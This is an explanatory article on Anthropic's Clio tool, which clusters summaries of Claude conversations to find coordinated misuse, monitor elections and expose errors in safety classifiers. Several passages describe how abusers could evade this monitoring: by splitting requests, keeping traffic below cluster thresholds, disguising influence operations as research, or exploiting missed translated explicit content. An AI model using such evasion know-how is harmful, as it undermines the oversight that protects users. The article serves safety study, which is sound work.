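# Miles McCain and the use of Clio in Anthropic's trust and safety work

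## What is Clio, and what was Miles McCain's part in it?

Clio is a tool that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, uses to study what people do with Claude. Claude summarises a large sample of conversations, and software groups the summaries by meaning, so that staff can study patterns of use without reading every chat. Miles McCain, a research engineer at Anthropic, built the version that Anthropic described publicly in December 2024. Clio is short for "Claude insights and observations". By August 2026, Anthropic had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights.

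Anthropic's researchers run Clio to learn about ordinary use of Claude. The company's Trust and Safety team, which enforces the Usage Policy (Anthropic's rules on what people may do with Claude), runs it to find abuse.

### Why reading the conversations doesn't work

A company that runs a chatbot has, in principle, a full record of what people do with it, but learning from that record is hard. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) gave four reasons for this in *Clio*, the paper that introduced the tool. People send Claude millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read. Many of those messages contain private or business information. Reviewing them is repetitive and sometimes distressing work. And a company that publishes its findings reveals information about its customers to competitors. Software can help with the first three problems but not the fourth, so Anthropic had to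 decide to publish despite it.

The other way to learn about risks is to test a model before release. Developers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. In its announcement of the paper *Clio* (2024), Anthropic called this approach top-down because it relies "on knowing what to look for in advance."

Much the same is true of safety classifiers, which are automated models that flag conversations likely to break the Usage Policy. Somebody has to decide beforehand which kinds of violation a classifier should catch.

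Clio works bottom-up, without a preset list of categories. It groups similar conversations, a model names the groups, and an analyst browses the names. The analyst can therefore find spam without suspecting it first. Tamkin and colleagues imagined an analyst who zooms in on the "Writing" area, finds a large group titled "Formulaic content generation for SEO" (search engine optimisation, or getting web pages to rank highly) and flags it for review.

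The contrast is slightly overstated, though, because someone still writes the question that Claude answers about each conversation, and that question limits which groups can form.

### From conversation to cluster

A Clio run starts with a sample of conversations, usually a random one. Tamkin and colleagues sampled in two ways. One was to pick conversations at random, which gives short and long chats the same weight. The other was to pick Claude's replies at random and keep only the latest one from each conversation, which favours long chats because they contain more replies. For their survey of ordinary use, they sampled one million conversations from a week in October 2024 and weighted them equally.

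Analysts can then narrow the sample by using Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, to screen each conversation with a yes-or-no question. Before the 2024 US election, the question was whether a conversation related even loosely to US politics or voting, and only those marked yes were kept. This optional step brings back some of the top-down approach, since the analyst has to name a subject first.

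Clio next extracts facets, which are individual attributes of a conversation. Ordinary code computes some of them, such as the number of turns. Claude 3 Haiku supplies others, such as the language, the user's overall request, or a concern score from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely concerning). For an open-ended facet such as the request, Haiku is instructed to answer in at most two sentences and to leave out names and other identifying details, which is the first of several privacy layers. It is also instructed to "assume neither good nor bad faith" and to be specific about harmful content, because a vague summary would be useless for monitoring.

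The results depend heavily on how the analyst words the question. Asking for the topic groups conversations about the same subject together, while asking about the user's prompting style groups the same conversations quite differently. In a 2026 post on a trial with outside researchers, Anthropic warned that a badly phrased question can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations. The company's own staff revise their questions many times over several weeks.

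Clio then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It uses a freely available model that has learned to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The model returns 768 numbers for each summary, so each summary becomes a point in 768-dimensional space. Two requests for help with a cover letter should lie close together even if they share few words.

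Clio divides the points into groups using k-means, a standard algorithm that long predates language models. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to minimize the total squared distance between points and their centres. Each resulting group, called a cluster, is a set of conversations whose summaries are similar in meaning.

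K-means puts every point in some cluster, whether or not a natural boundary exists. Tamkin and colleagues accepted this, arguing that types of conversation blend into one another and that k-means worked "surprisingly well" for identifying neighbourhoods in that continuum. The number of clusters, k, can run to many thousands for large samples. They kept the exact values secret because someone planning abuse could use them to work out how much traffic they could send without it forming a separate cluster.

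Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, then names each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from the cluster and 50 contrasting examples, which are the summaries closest to the cluster's centre that belong to other clusters. From these it writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words. The contrasting examples steer the model towards a title that shows what sets the cluster apart. Without them, it might well call a cluster of homework questions "Help with homework". The instructions give that as an example of a title that is too general, and "Assist with high school math homework" as a better one.

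Thousands of titles are still too many to browse, so Clio builds a hierarchy above them:

1. It embeds the cluster titles and descriptions and uses k-means to gather them into neighbourhoods of about 40, because the full list may not fit into what Claude can take in at once.
2. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, again with a view of the nearest clusters outside it.
3. Claude merges duplicates across neighbourhoods.
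4. Claude assigns every cluster to its best parent, from a list in shuffled order so that position doesn't sway the choice.
5. Claude renames each parent to fit the clusters that it actually received.

Clio repeats these steps until the top level is small enough. The number of clusters shrinks by about the same factor at each level. With L levels, the target factor is (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)), where n_top and n_base are the numbers of clusters at the top and the bottom. For 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the target factor is one tenth, which gives a target of 100 clusters for the middle level. The instructions for this stage also include a slight preference for titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which makes sense for a monitoring tool but means the names aren't a wholly neutral description of the traffic.

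Finally, an algorithm called UMAP reduces the 768 dimensions to two, giving analysts a map on which similar conversations appear near each other. Analysts can zoom from broad categories to narrow ones, or colour the map by another facet, for example to see where Spanish is common or where Claude often refuses. They can also see how a cluster has changed over time, or view the same hierarchy as a tree of nested lists. In research they see only the clusters, but in enforcement work a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts.

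### One conversation, followed through

Tamkin and colleagues illustrated the process with WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations. One user asked for a social media caption for a short video called "Why Your Local Small Business Should Be Using Video Marketing?" Clio summarized this as a request for a caption for a video about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses, already changing the topic from video marketing to digital marketing.

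Clio put the summary in a base cluster titled "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", without the detail about the small business. The mid-level cluster was "Create and optimize diverse social media content across platforms", and the top-level cluster was "Develop digital marketing strategies and content for diverse business needs".

That top category still gives a fair idea of the request, but others don't. A philosophical question about things that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real" and a technical question about the computing power needed to train a language model both ended up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". Someone looking for abuse would learn little from a heading like that, so the base clusters matter most for safety work.

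### What a run costs

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. Facet extraction accounts for $45.00 of this because it is the only step in the estimate where a model reads every conversation in full. They assumed an average conversation of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge), plus 300 tokens of instructions and a 100-token answer. At 2024 prices for Claude 3 Haiku, the input costs $32.50 and the output costs $12.50. Naming the clusters adds $3.75, and building the hierarchy adds six cents.

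This rough figure assumes one written answer per conversation and leaves out the screening step and the analysts' time. A run with several facets that need written answers would cost more. Even so, cost isn't what limits the use of a tool like this. A person who spent one minute on each of the 100,000 conversations would need nearly 1,700 hours.

### What McCain did

The paper has 21 authors, with Alex Tamkin and McCain as joint first authors, and it states who did what. Tamkin proposed the idea, led the project and the writing, and built a first proof of concept with Deep Ganguli, who heads Anthropic's societal impacts team. McCain built the scalable system that the paper describes and ran most of the experiments. He also led the consultation with civil society organisations and contributed heavily to the experimental design, analysis and writing. Others led particular parts of the work.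 For example, Kunal Handa ran the experiments on common uses, and Esin Durmus designed the first multilingual experiments.

*It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025), an article in The Verge, describes McCain as the person who built Clio. He did build the working system, but the idea did not originate with him.

According to the paper, the team consulted experts in privacy, safety and civil liberties, who prompted it to test Clio in more languages and explain its privacy mechanisms more clearly. The experts also raised the question of government access to the data.

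All 21 authors made the paper's claims about what Clio can do, and McCain has made few public remarks of his own. He told Field that he was "pretty surprised" that the team could be so open about areas where Anthropic's "existing systems were falling short". He said that in late 2024, when Anthropic wanted to know how people might misuse Claude around elections, the societal impacts team built the infrastructure and ran periodic analyses, and the safety team used the results to set its priorities. He also said that conversations don't show what people go on to do with Claude's answers, so researchers have to "sort of guess what the actual impact on society will be", which he called a "really important limitation".

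McCain also joined Ganguli, Durmus and Tamkin in a 47-minute recorded conversation that Anthropic released with the paper. The software developer Willison (2024) quoted two passages from it on his blog. In one, a speaker explains that the team can check whether Claude's web development advice is as useful in Spanish as in English. Willison didn't identify the speaker in either passage, so neither can be attributed to McCain.

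### What became of the tool

In December 2024 Anthropic was still rolling Clio out across its enforcement systems. A year later McCain told Field that, after the paper came out, the company had made Clio an "important part of our safety monitoring stack". This is an employee's account of a tool he built, and the article gives no supporting figures, but it fits Field's report that teams well beyond McCain's had adopted Clio.

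The change of name appears in a note dated 24 August 2026 on Anthropic's original announcement. That spring, Anthropic had let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, design their own studies with the tool, each on roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups saw only the aggregated results. In October 2026 the company was using the tool on election traffic again, and *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) takes its figures on political conversations from a run over 250,000 conversations from a single week.

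## How did Clio find coordinated misuse and watch for unforeseen risks?

Most content rules apply to one conversation at a time. A request for bomb-making instructions breaks the rules whoever sends it, and a reviewer or safety classifier can tell that from the text. Coordinated misuse spans many accounts or conversations, each of which may look harmless alone, so it is harder to detect.

A request for search keywords about garden sheds, for example, is ordinary marketing work. An operator who sends it from several hundred automated accounts breaks Anthropic's ban on coordinated abuse, but someone who read any one of those chats alone would rightly see nothing wrong with it.

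Evidence of coordination only appears when somebody compares accounts. Suppose that one account in 10,000 asks for keywords about sheds in a normal week (these numbers are invented). Among a million accounts, that would be about 100. If 2,000 ask in one week, chance is a poor explanation. The cause might be a network of bots, or an online marketing course that set all its students the same exercise. So a large cluster is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove misuse.

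### Why group by meaning?

A simple way to spot repetition is to search for matching text, which catches a spammer who pastes the same message everywhere but misses one who varies the wording. For example, "List 30 search terms for garden sheds" and "What do people type into Google when they need somewhere to keep a lawnmower?" are similar requests with almost no words in common.

Clio compares summaries instead, and Claude would summarise both messages as requests for search keywords about sheds. Tamkin and colleagues reported that Clio grouped several networks whose formats would have evaded simpler string matching.

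Summaries can also leave out the evidence of coordination. If an operator gives every account a different topic, and the analyst has asked Claude only about topics, the accounts will be spread across many clusters. Asking about the structure of the prompts might group them together, but the analyst has to think of that question first.

### Three networks

Field writes that McCain and Tamkin worked with Anthropic's safety staff to look for harmful uses of Claude. The paper describes three cases of abuse found through Clio runs.

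In one, many different accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords about the same topic. Anthropic's announcement of the paper dates the discovery to late September 2024. The accounts were automated, and their operators were using the free version of Claude.ai to produce spam. No single conversation broke the Usage Policy. The team investigated, concluded that the accounts were engaged in coordinated abuse, and removed them. Field reported that Anthropic's safety classifiers hadn't detected the network, as one would expect of tools that classify each conversation separately.

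Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts, all using an identical complex prompt structure. Each conversation broke the Usage Policy, which bans sexually explicit content, but Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation of that kind. Tamkin and colleagues state that the company removed these accounts for their coordinated behaviour, not their content. The shared prompt is good evidence of a common source, since strangers rarely write the same elaborate prompt independently. But people also copy prompts from each other, so the team still had to examine the accounts.

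In the remaining case, account holders were reselling access to Claude without permission. Several accounts had produced a suspiciously large amount of traffic, and further investigation revealed the resale. A research run, which uses Clio to study general patterns with all its privacy layers on, might well have hidden this case because it discards clusters that come from too few accounts. A safety run, which uses Clio for enforcement, keeps those clusters.

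These cases are good evidence that Clio can find abuse that a conversation-by-conversation check would miss, and the keyword network is the clearest example. They show little about how much abuse it finds. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many accounts Anthropic removed, so the networks could have had dozens of members or thousands.

They also don't report what share of networks they missed. When they tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats, it put 94% under the right high-level topic, but sorting chats by topic is a different task from noticing that one operator is behind them. A better test would be to plant artificial networks of various sizes in ordinary traffic and count how many the analysts find.

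### From a cluster to a ban

When an analyst found a suspicious cluster, a few designated Trust and Safety staff reviewed it. They were authorized to read conversations flagged for breaking the Usage Policy, and did so in a secure environment. They then investigated the accounts behind the cluster and removed any they found had broken the rules.

Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Anthropic did not take automated action based solely on Clio's clusters and should treat them as leads that need more checking. They added that automated action would require more rigorous analysis and human oversight.

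Clio's clustering method is a good reason for this caution. K-means assigns every conversation to some cluster, and a cluster's title may fit most of its members but not all. If 380 of the 400 accounts in a cluster belonged to a spam network, automatically banning the whole cluster would be 95% accurate but would still ban 20 people who had done nothing wrong.

Human review is less helpful for judging intent. A political scientist and someone planning a disinformation campaign might send the same request for profiles of undecided voters. Account records can add clues, such as hundreds of accounts behaving identically. But Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't establish what a user intends and may not catch misuse that someone splits into innocuous pieces and sends to different models.

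### Computer use in October 2024

Anthropic also used Clio to look for unknown unknowns, which are risks that nobody had thought to test for. It did this when it expected surprises, for example at the launch of a new capability or in the run-up to an election.

In October 2024 Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop through software tools. The company had tried to map the risks and had red-teamed the model before release, but it accepted that it couldn't foresee everything that might go wrong. After the launch, Claude picked out conversations in which it had operated a computer, and the team ran Clio on a large sample of them. The Trust and Safety team used the results to refine its safety measures, understand the harms better and act against accounts that had broken the rules.

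This case is hard to judge from outside because Tamkin and colleagues don't name any of the harms. According to a footnote, Anthropic also runs Clio for safety investigations on some traffic from its API, the interface through which developers build Claude into their own software, but the paper leaves out all results from that traffic. That is probably why the harms aren't named. There is evidence that Anthropic used Clio to monitor a launch and acted on what it found, but no public example of a computer-use risk that Clio revealed after testing had missed it.

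### The 2024 US election

The election work is better documented. In the months before the vote, Anthropic worried that people might use Claude to mass-produce misleading content, aim disinformation at particular groups, or impersonate candidates and election officials. It also worried about harms it hadn't anticipated.

The team ran Clio on conversations that Claude had identified as related to US politics, voting or democratic participation, and Trust and Safety staff reviewed the resulting clusters. Many were benign, such as requests to explain the US political system or help with academic research. Staff flagged others for a closer look, often with further Clio runs and a limited manual review. In some cases, this led to accounts being removed.

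This fits McCain's account that his team ran the analyses and the safety team set the priorities. He also told Field that the two groups sit a couple of rows of desks apart and share a Slack channel where his team can raise concerns.

Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which the Usage Policy at the time already banned. The search for unknown risks therefore mainly found a known one, and Tamkin and colleagues describe no new kind of election harm. This is mildly reassuring, and it probably helped the safety team decide where to spend its time. But Clio can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent, so other misuse may have gone undetected. Someone running a careful influence operation, for example, would have good reason to make each request look like academic research.

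Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that in the week of the election, 2–8 November, about two-thirds of election-related conversations asked Claude to explain or analyse politics, or to analyse political data. Election topics made up less than 1% of Claude.ai conversations, and a small proportion of those broke the rules. The company also counted about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide over the year. That total includes warnings as well as bans, and Anthropic doesn't credit it to Clio, so it can't replace the missing count of removals.

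An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, welcomed the use of Clio but criticised its timing as "better late than never". The criticism is fair, because India, South Africa, Mexico, the United Kingdom, France and the European Union had all held elections earlier that year. Anthropic had prepared for those elections by testing Claude's answers in advance.

The snap election France called in the summer of 2024 shows what such testing can miss. Claude's training data ended in April, so the model couldn't give the right timing for the vote. Anthropic responded by making the model's cutoff date clearer to users. The problem was unforeseen and fairly mundane, but it arose before the company had applied Clio to any election.

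### The 2026 midterms

Two years later, Anthropic ran a new analysis before the midterm elections. It used a random sample of 250,000 US consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 21 to 27 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026). The percentages Anthropic published are all shares of US conversations, not of political or election-related ones, so they convert directly into approximate counts.

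| Type of conversation | Share of US conversations | Implied number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |
| Breaking the election rules | 0.002% | 5 |

The published misuse percentage corresponds to about five conversations. If all five were among the 1,275 on elections or voting, the violation rate there would be about 0.4%. That is still low, but it is 200 times the published percentage because it is calculated from a smaller set of conversations.

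A rate based on five violations is also very imprecise. If the sample did contain five, the usual 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well) would run from about two to twelve per 250,000. The count may also have been lower. EconoTimes reported that the 0.01% figure for voting advice was the upper end of such an interval, not the central estimate. If the same is true of the 0.002% figure, the sample may have contained only one violating conversation, because one case in 250,000 gives an upper limit of about 0.002%.

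Errors in labelling matter even more at this scale. A model that wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 50,000 as a violation would produce five violations from a sample that contained none. A model that overlooked subtle violations would make the figure too low. The safest reading is that obvious election misuse was rare on Claude.ai that week. The figure can't support finer claims, such as that misuse had halved or doubled since an earlier date.

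A comparison with 2024 would be especially unreliable because the rules seem to have changed. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards*, published in April 2026, describes a test of Claude with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, and gives creating campaign content as an example of a legitimate request. In 2024, campaign material was the main thing the company removed. A lower violation rate in 2026 could therefore reflect a narrower rule, even if people's behavior hadn't changed.

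The figures for the broader categories also depend on how those categories are defined. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's data, puts politics at about half a percent of US conversations, 66th out of 189 topics and next to home furnishing. The 5.75% figure is more than ten times as high, which seems to be largely because it also includes public policy research, social issues and help with government services.

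The timing of a sample also matters. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US Claude.ai conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were specifically about elections or voting, roughly ten times the election share in the September sample. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide on judicial races and ballot measures. Anthropic again described misuse as rare, but a rate from a quiet week in September is weak evidence about Election Day, when someone trying to mislead voters would have the most reason to act.

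### What a random sample leaves out

A random sample is a good way to estimate how common something is, but a poor way to catch a particular offender. Suppose US users had ten million conversations with Claude in a week (an invented total), and Anthropic sampled 250,000 of them, or one in 40. A spam network with 1,000 conversations would contribute about 25 to the sample, perhaps enough for an analyst to notice. A network with 100 would contribute two or three, which would probably go unnoticed in a larger cluster about marketing.

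A single dangerous conversation would have a 2.5% chance of entering the sample. Even if it did, Clio would be unlikely to show it separately, because a cluster needs many similar conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare but consequential acts, such as one case of extreme misuse. One conversation may be enough for some of the worst things a person could do with an AI model. A larger sample or a narrower screening question would help with small networks, but one conversation still wouldn't form a cluster.

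Anthropic has other tools for those cases. Its election safeguards in 2026 included automated classifiers that look for possible violations, and Anthropic also described a threat intelligence team that investigates and disrupts coordinated abuse. Clio can provide leads for such a team, but it can't replace a check on each conversation.

Clio also can't track what happens to Claude's answers outside the chat, where people can copy and post them anywhere. This limits Anthropic's 2024 argument that chatbots carry less risk of amplification than social media because they mostly talk to one person at a time. Clio could show that a network had asked for thousands of keywords, and staff could close its accounts, without Anthropic learning whether anyone had read the spam. McCain's remark that researchers are left to guess at the real effect on society applies here. He told Field that this "makes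 it hard to study some of the most important problems."

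## How did Clio reveal mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers?

The classifiers that check individual conversations sometimes flag harmless ones (false positives) and miss ones that contain violations (false negatives). Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the classifiers as Claude models that the company has prompted or trained to detect particular kinds of violation. After a flag, Anthropic can steer Claude's reply with extra instructions or, in a few cases, stop it. It can also warn users or close their accounts. A false positive can therefore make Claude less useful to someone who has done nothing wrong.

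Anthropic used Clio to get a second assessment of the conversations its safety classifiers had reviewed, because a classifier's output doesn't show which of its flags are mistaken.

### Two ratings of the same conversations

Tamkin and colleagues took a random sample of 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from 31 October to 13 November 2024, with equal weight for long and short chats. Clio grouped them into clusters, and a Claude model gave each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5. The prompt included an example of each score. A friendly chat about favourite books was a 1, a heated but civil political debate was a 2, and explicit threats of violence were a 5.

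The paper is inconsistent about which model did the scoring. The main text names Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but an appendix lists the concern score among the facets that the smaller Claude 3 Haiku extracts.

For each cluster, the team compared the average concern score with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. They plotted each cluster as a dot, with the flagged share on the horizontal axis and the concern score on the vertical axis. Where the two measures agree, the dots run from the bottom left (harmless and rarely flagged) to the top right (concerning and often flagged).

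The other two corners may show mistakes. A dot in the top left is a cluster with a high concern score but few flags, so it may contain false negatives. A dot in the bottom right has many flags but a low concern score, which suggests false positives. For example, a cluster about choosing profile pictures and headshots was over-flagged, while a cluster of requests for explicit content was under-flagged.

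To keep the plot readable, the team left out clusters with an average concern score below 1.75. This removed the most obviously harmless clusters, where any over-flagging would be hardest to defend. Analysts could also look for false positives by running Clio on flagged conversations alone and picking out the clusters with low concern scores.

### What the correlation means

Across clusters, the two measures had a correlation of r = 0.71, where 1 would put every dot on a rising straight line and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Squaring 0.71 gives about 0.50, so the measures share roughly half of their variation between clusters. The rest could come from classifier errors, scoring errors or differences in what the two systems measure.

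The 0.71 figure is a correlation and doesn't measure the classifiers' accuracy. Classifiers that caught exactly a third of the violations in every cluster could still correlate perfectly with the concern score. Averages also hide disagreements about single conversations, so the two systems may agree less on individual chats than on clusters.

The two systems also measure different things, so they would sometimes disagree even if both worked perfectly. The classifiers look for violations of the Usage Policy, whereas the scoring prompt is used to rate how concerning a conversation is "from a safety perspective". The prompt's example of a 4 is a conversation involving potential self-harm, but someone who tells Claude about such thoughts hasn't necessarily broken any rule. The keyword network did break the rules, but its requests would probably have scored low.

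### Harmless chats that the classifiers flagged

Anthropic's safety classifiers often mistakenly flagged job seekers who asked for help with their résumés. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the personal information in résumés may have caused these errors, because such information also appears in attempts to target or track people, which the Usage Policy bans.

The classifiers also flagged several clusters of harmless programming questions, many of them related to security or networking. In announcing the paper, Tamkin and colleagues gave web scraping (automatically collecting data from websites) as another example and explained that the classifiers had misclassified some of these questions as hacking attempts.

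The classifiers also often wrongly flagged conversations about combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy role-playing game. In an invented example from the paper, a paladin's entry lists armour, hit points and the damage from a flaming greatsword. Tamkin and colleagues don't explain the error, but the classifiers may have been reacting to words about weapons and injuries.

These examples are convincing because anyone can see that résumé advice is harmless. They also help the people who maintain the classifiers. One mistaken flag could be a fluke, but a cluster of them points to a kind of conversation that the classifier handles badly, and the team can then collect examples of it.

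The paper and the announcement differ on how often the errors occurred. For both résumés and Dungeons & Dragons, the paper uses "often" and the announcement uses "sometimes." Neither gives a rate.

### Violations that the classifiers missed

The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content. The paper gives no cause, but the classifiers may have been trained mainly on requests for new material.

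The paper does give flag rates for two other clusters. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in "write an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content" and 31% in "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes".

It is tempting to conclude that the classifiers missed 69% of the violations in the role-play cluster, but that would only follow if every conversation in it broke the rules. Suppose the cluster held 1,000 conversations (an invented total) and all 310 flags were correct. The number of misses would then depend on how many conversations were real violations:

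| Real violations | Flagged | Missed | Share of violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 310 | 690 | 69% |
| 600 | 310 | 290 | 48% |
| 310 | 310 | 0 | 0% |

The cluster's name doesn't show which row is closest to the truth, since "sensitive themes" could cover a story about grief as well as explicit sex. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which includes guidance for researchers who use the tool, warns that cluster names tend to emphasise the most concerning conversations, so a name can sound worse than the typical conversation in the cluster. It advises against using such clusters to measure how common a harm is. It also notes that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, so another run might not have produced a cluster with a 31% rate.

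The novel-writing cluster is stronger evidence of missed violations because its title describes extreme sexual content. Even there, the 40% of conversations that went unflagged is a rough upper limit on the share the classifiers missed.

A missed flag also doesn't mean that the user got what they asked for. Claude may have refused the request, and Tamkin and colleagues note that Anthropic ran other classifiers that this analysis left out. The concern score doesn't show whether Claude complied, because a conversation can score highly even if Claude refused. The number of violating requests that Claude complied with and no classifier caught would be a better measure of the remaining risk, but the paper doesn't report it.

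### How far can the concern score be trusted?

For this comparison, Tamkin and colleagues assumed that the concern score was right wherever the classifiers disagreed with it. But a disagreement shows only that at least one system is wrong, or that they are measuring different things. Common sense is enough to resolve the disagreement over résumé advice. For role-play with sensitive themes, somebody would have to read a sample of the conversations, and the paper reports no such check for that cluster.

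Errors that both systems make are harder to find. If the scoring model had also mistaken Dungeons & Dragons for real violence, the cluster would have appeared in the top right and looked like a correct detection. A harm that neither system recognised would appear in the bottom left, among the recipes and homework. This is a concern because the classifiers Anthropic described in 2025 are also Claude models, and related models are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

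The comparison also works only if errors are concentrated in particular clusters. Ten thousand missed violations spread evenly over thousands of clusters would barely move any of the dots.

The main evidence for the score is a test in which people and Claude each rated 200 conversations for potential harm. The rank correlation between their ratings, which measures how similarly they ordered the conversations, was 0.84. It would be the same if Claude scored every conversation one point too high, but the measure is still reasonable because analysts use the score to compare clusters.

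The correlation of 0.84 is a good result, but the choice of conversations probably made it easier to achieve. Half were chosen at random, and Anthropic's safety tools had already flagged the other half. If the people and the model had both ranked every flagged conversation above every random one but agreed on nothing else, the correlation would still have been about 0.75. Some of the measured agreement may therefore come from telling ordinary chats from flagged ones, which is fairly easy.

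The sample was also poorly suited to testing for false negatives, which are violations that nothing had flagged, because they could only have come from the random half. If one in 100 ordinary conversations contained such a violation (again an invented rate), the test would have included about one missed violation.

### Do the clusters hold up?

Reviewers judged 96% of the summaries of those 200 conversations accurate (93% for the random half and 98% for the flagged half). Errors usually occurred in long conversations with several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the most harmful ones. Clio could then put a mostly innocent conversation into an alarming cluster.

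In a larger check of 5,904 cluster assignments, an average of 3% of the conversations in each cluster didn't clearly belong there. The titles were accurate for 99% of clusters from random traffic and 96% of those from flagged traffic. The inaccurate titles for flagged traffic were usually too vague about the type of harm.

Clio sorted synthetic chats about ordinary subjects by topic with 94% accuracy. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about concerning subjects, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84% across 18 topics.

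Tamkin and colleagues offer several reasons for the drop. Claude can be evasive about harmful material, which may have affected both its labels and the test conversations it wrote. Some categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. These explanations are plausible, but the concern remains because categories also overlap in real conversations, and an evasive model would be a problem in real monitoring.

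Accuracy on the ordinary set was similar across 15 languages, from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. The paper doesn't give the same breakdown for the concerning set, which would have been useful because translated content was one of the classifiers' weak spots. Even perfect sorting by topic wouldn't show that the concern scores were right.

The false positives seem better established than the false negatives. Anthropic's 2026 guidance warns that Claude tends to name a problem, even a minor one, when asked about harms. If a model with that tendency gives a cluster a low concern score, the cluster is probably harmless. A high score is weaker evidence of harm, so a person needs to check it.

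### What changed afterwards

McCain told Field he was surprised by how open the team could be in publishing this research. His surprise is understandable, because disclosing that classifiers miss translated sexual content also informs would-be abusers. Field writes that the team published the research hoping to help other companies flag their own weaknesses, and that it led Anthropic to step up its detection of coordinated misuse.

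It is less clear whether Anthropic fixed these particular errors. The announcement says that highlighting the false positives helped the safety systems flag only real violations, but neither it nor the paper gives error rates from before and after any change. To show an improvement, Anthropic would need to have people label a fixed set of conversations, run the old and new classifiers on it, and report the rates of false positives and false negatives for each.

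In the recorded conversation that Willison quoted, Tamkin and colleagues described a related use of Clio, which was to make Claude refuse less rather than to correct the classifiers. The team could look for clusters with high refusal or flag rates, decide which refusals were unnecessary, and have people write new training examples on those topics. Anthropic also generated synthetic examples, and it didn't train on users' own conversations for this purpose.

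Anthropic has continued to use Clio alongside its classifiers. It reported that its investigators had used both to find and ban accounts behind harms that standard detection hadn't caught. In the 2026 trial with outside researchers, it passed clusters that showed violations to its enforcement staff, now called the Safeguards team.

A classifier for nuclear topics also flagged some harmless discussions of current events. Anthropic found that summarising several flagged conversations together gave enough context to recognise them as harmless. It summarised them using hierarchical summarisation, a separate technique from Clio.

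Anthropic has published some figures for later classifiers. CyberScoop reported that when Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it said false positives from its safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had fallen by a factor of ten since it first described those safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that made the system switch users to a less capable model after biology questions about 85% less often in testing.

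Those are large improvements for users, but neither figure covers the résumé, programming or role-play errors from 2024, and Anthropic doesn't credit the improvements to Clio. Interpreting a fall in false positives also requires knowing the false negative rate, since a classifier that flagged nothing would have no false positives.

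## What does safety monitoring with Clio cost users in privacy?

Users lose more privacy in Clio's safety runs than in its research runs. In a research run, Anthropic's staff see only descriptions of clusters, and Clio applies four layers of protection to keep personal details out of them. In a safety run, Anthropic turns off two of those layers and lets authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Staff need to do this because they can't close a spam network's accounts without knowing which accounts they are.

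### Which protections do safety runs drop?

In a research run, the layers work in this order:

1. Claude summarises each conversation, with an instruction to leave out private information.
2. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. Claude writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again with an instruction to leave out private information.
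4. A model reads the descriptions, and Clio removes every cluster in which it finds private information.

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, to include anything that could identify a small group or an organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff.

Safety runs omit the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit because both would hinder enforcement. A size threshold could hide an abuser with only two or three accounts, and the audit would remove a cluster about harassing a named person, which the safety team would want to see. But without these safeguards, a cluster can consist of one person's conversations, and its description may amount to a profile of that person.

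Only a few authorised staff can see the results of safety runs, and they can also open example conversations from a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many staff have this access or how many conversations those staff have opened.

Safety runs also cover more customers. The research results in the 2024 paper came only from Free and Pro users, while safety runs included some API traffic as well. Both left out trusted organisations with zero data retention agreements. Under these agreements, Anthropic doesn't store a customer's prompts or Claude's answers, except where it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse, but it still keeps the results from its safety classifiers. Only approved commercial customers can get these agreements.

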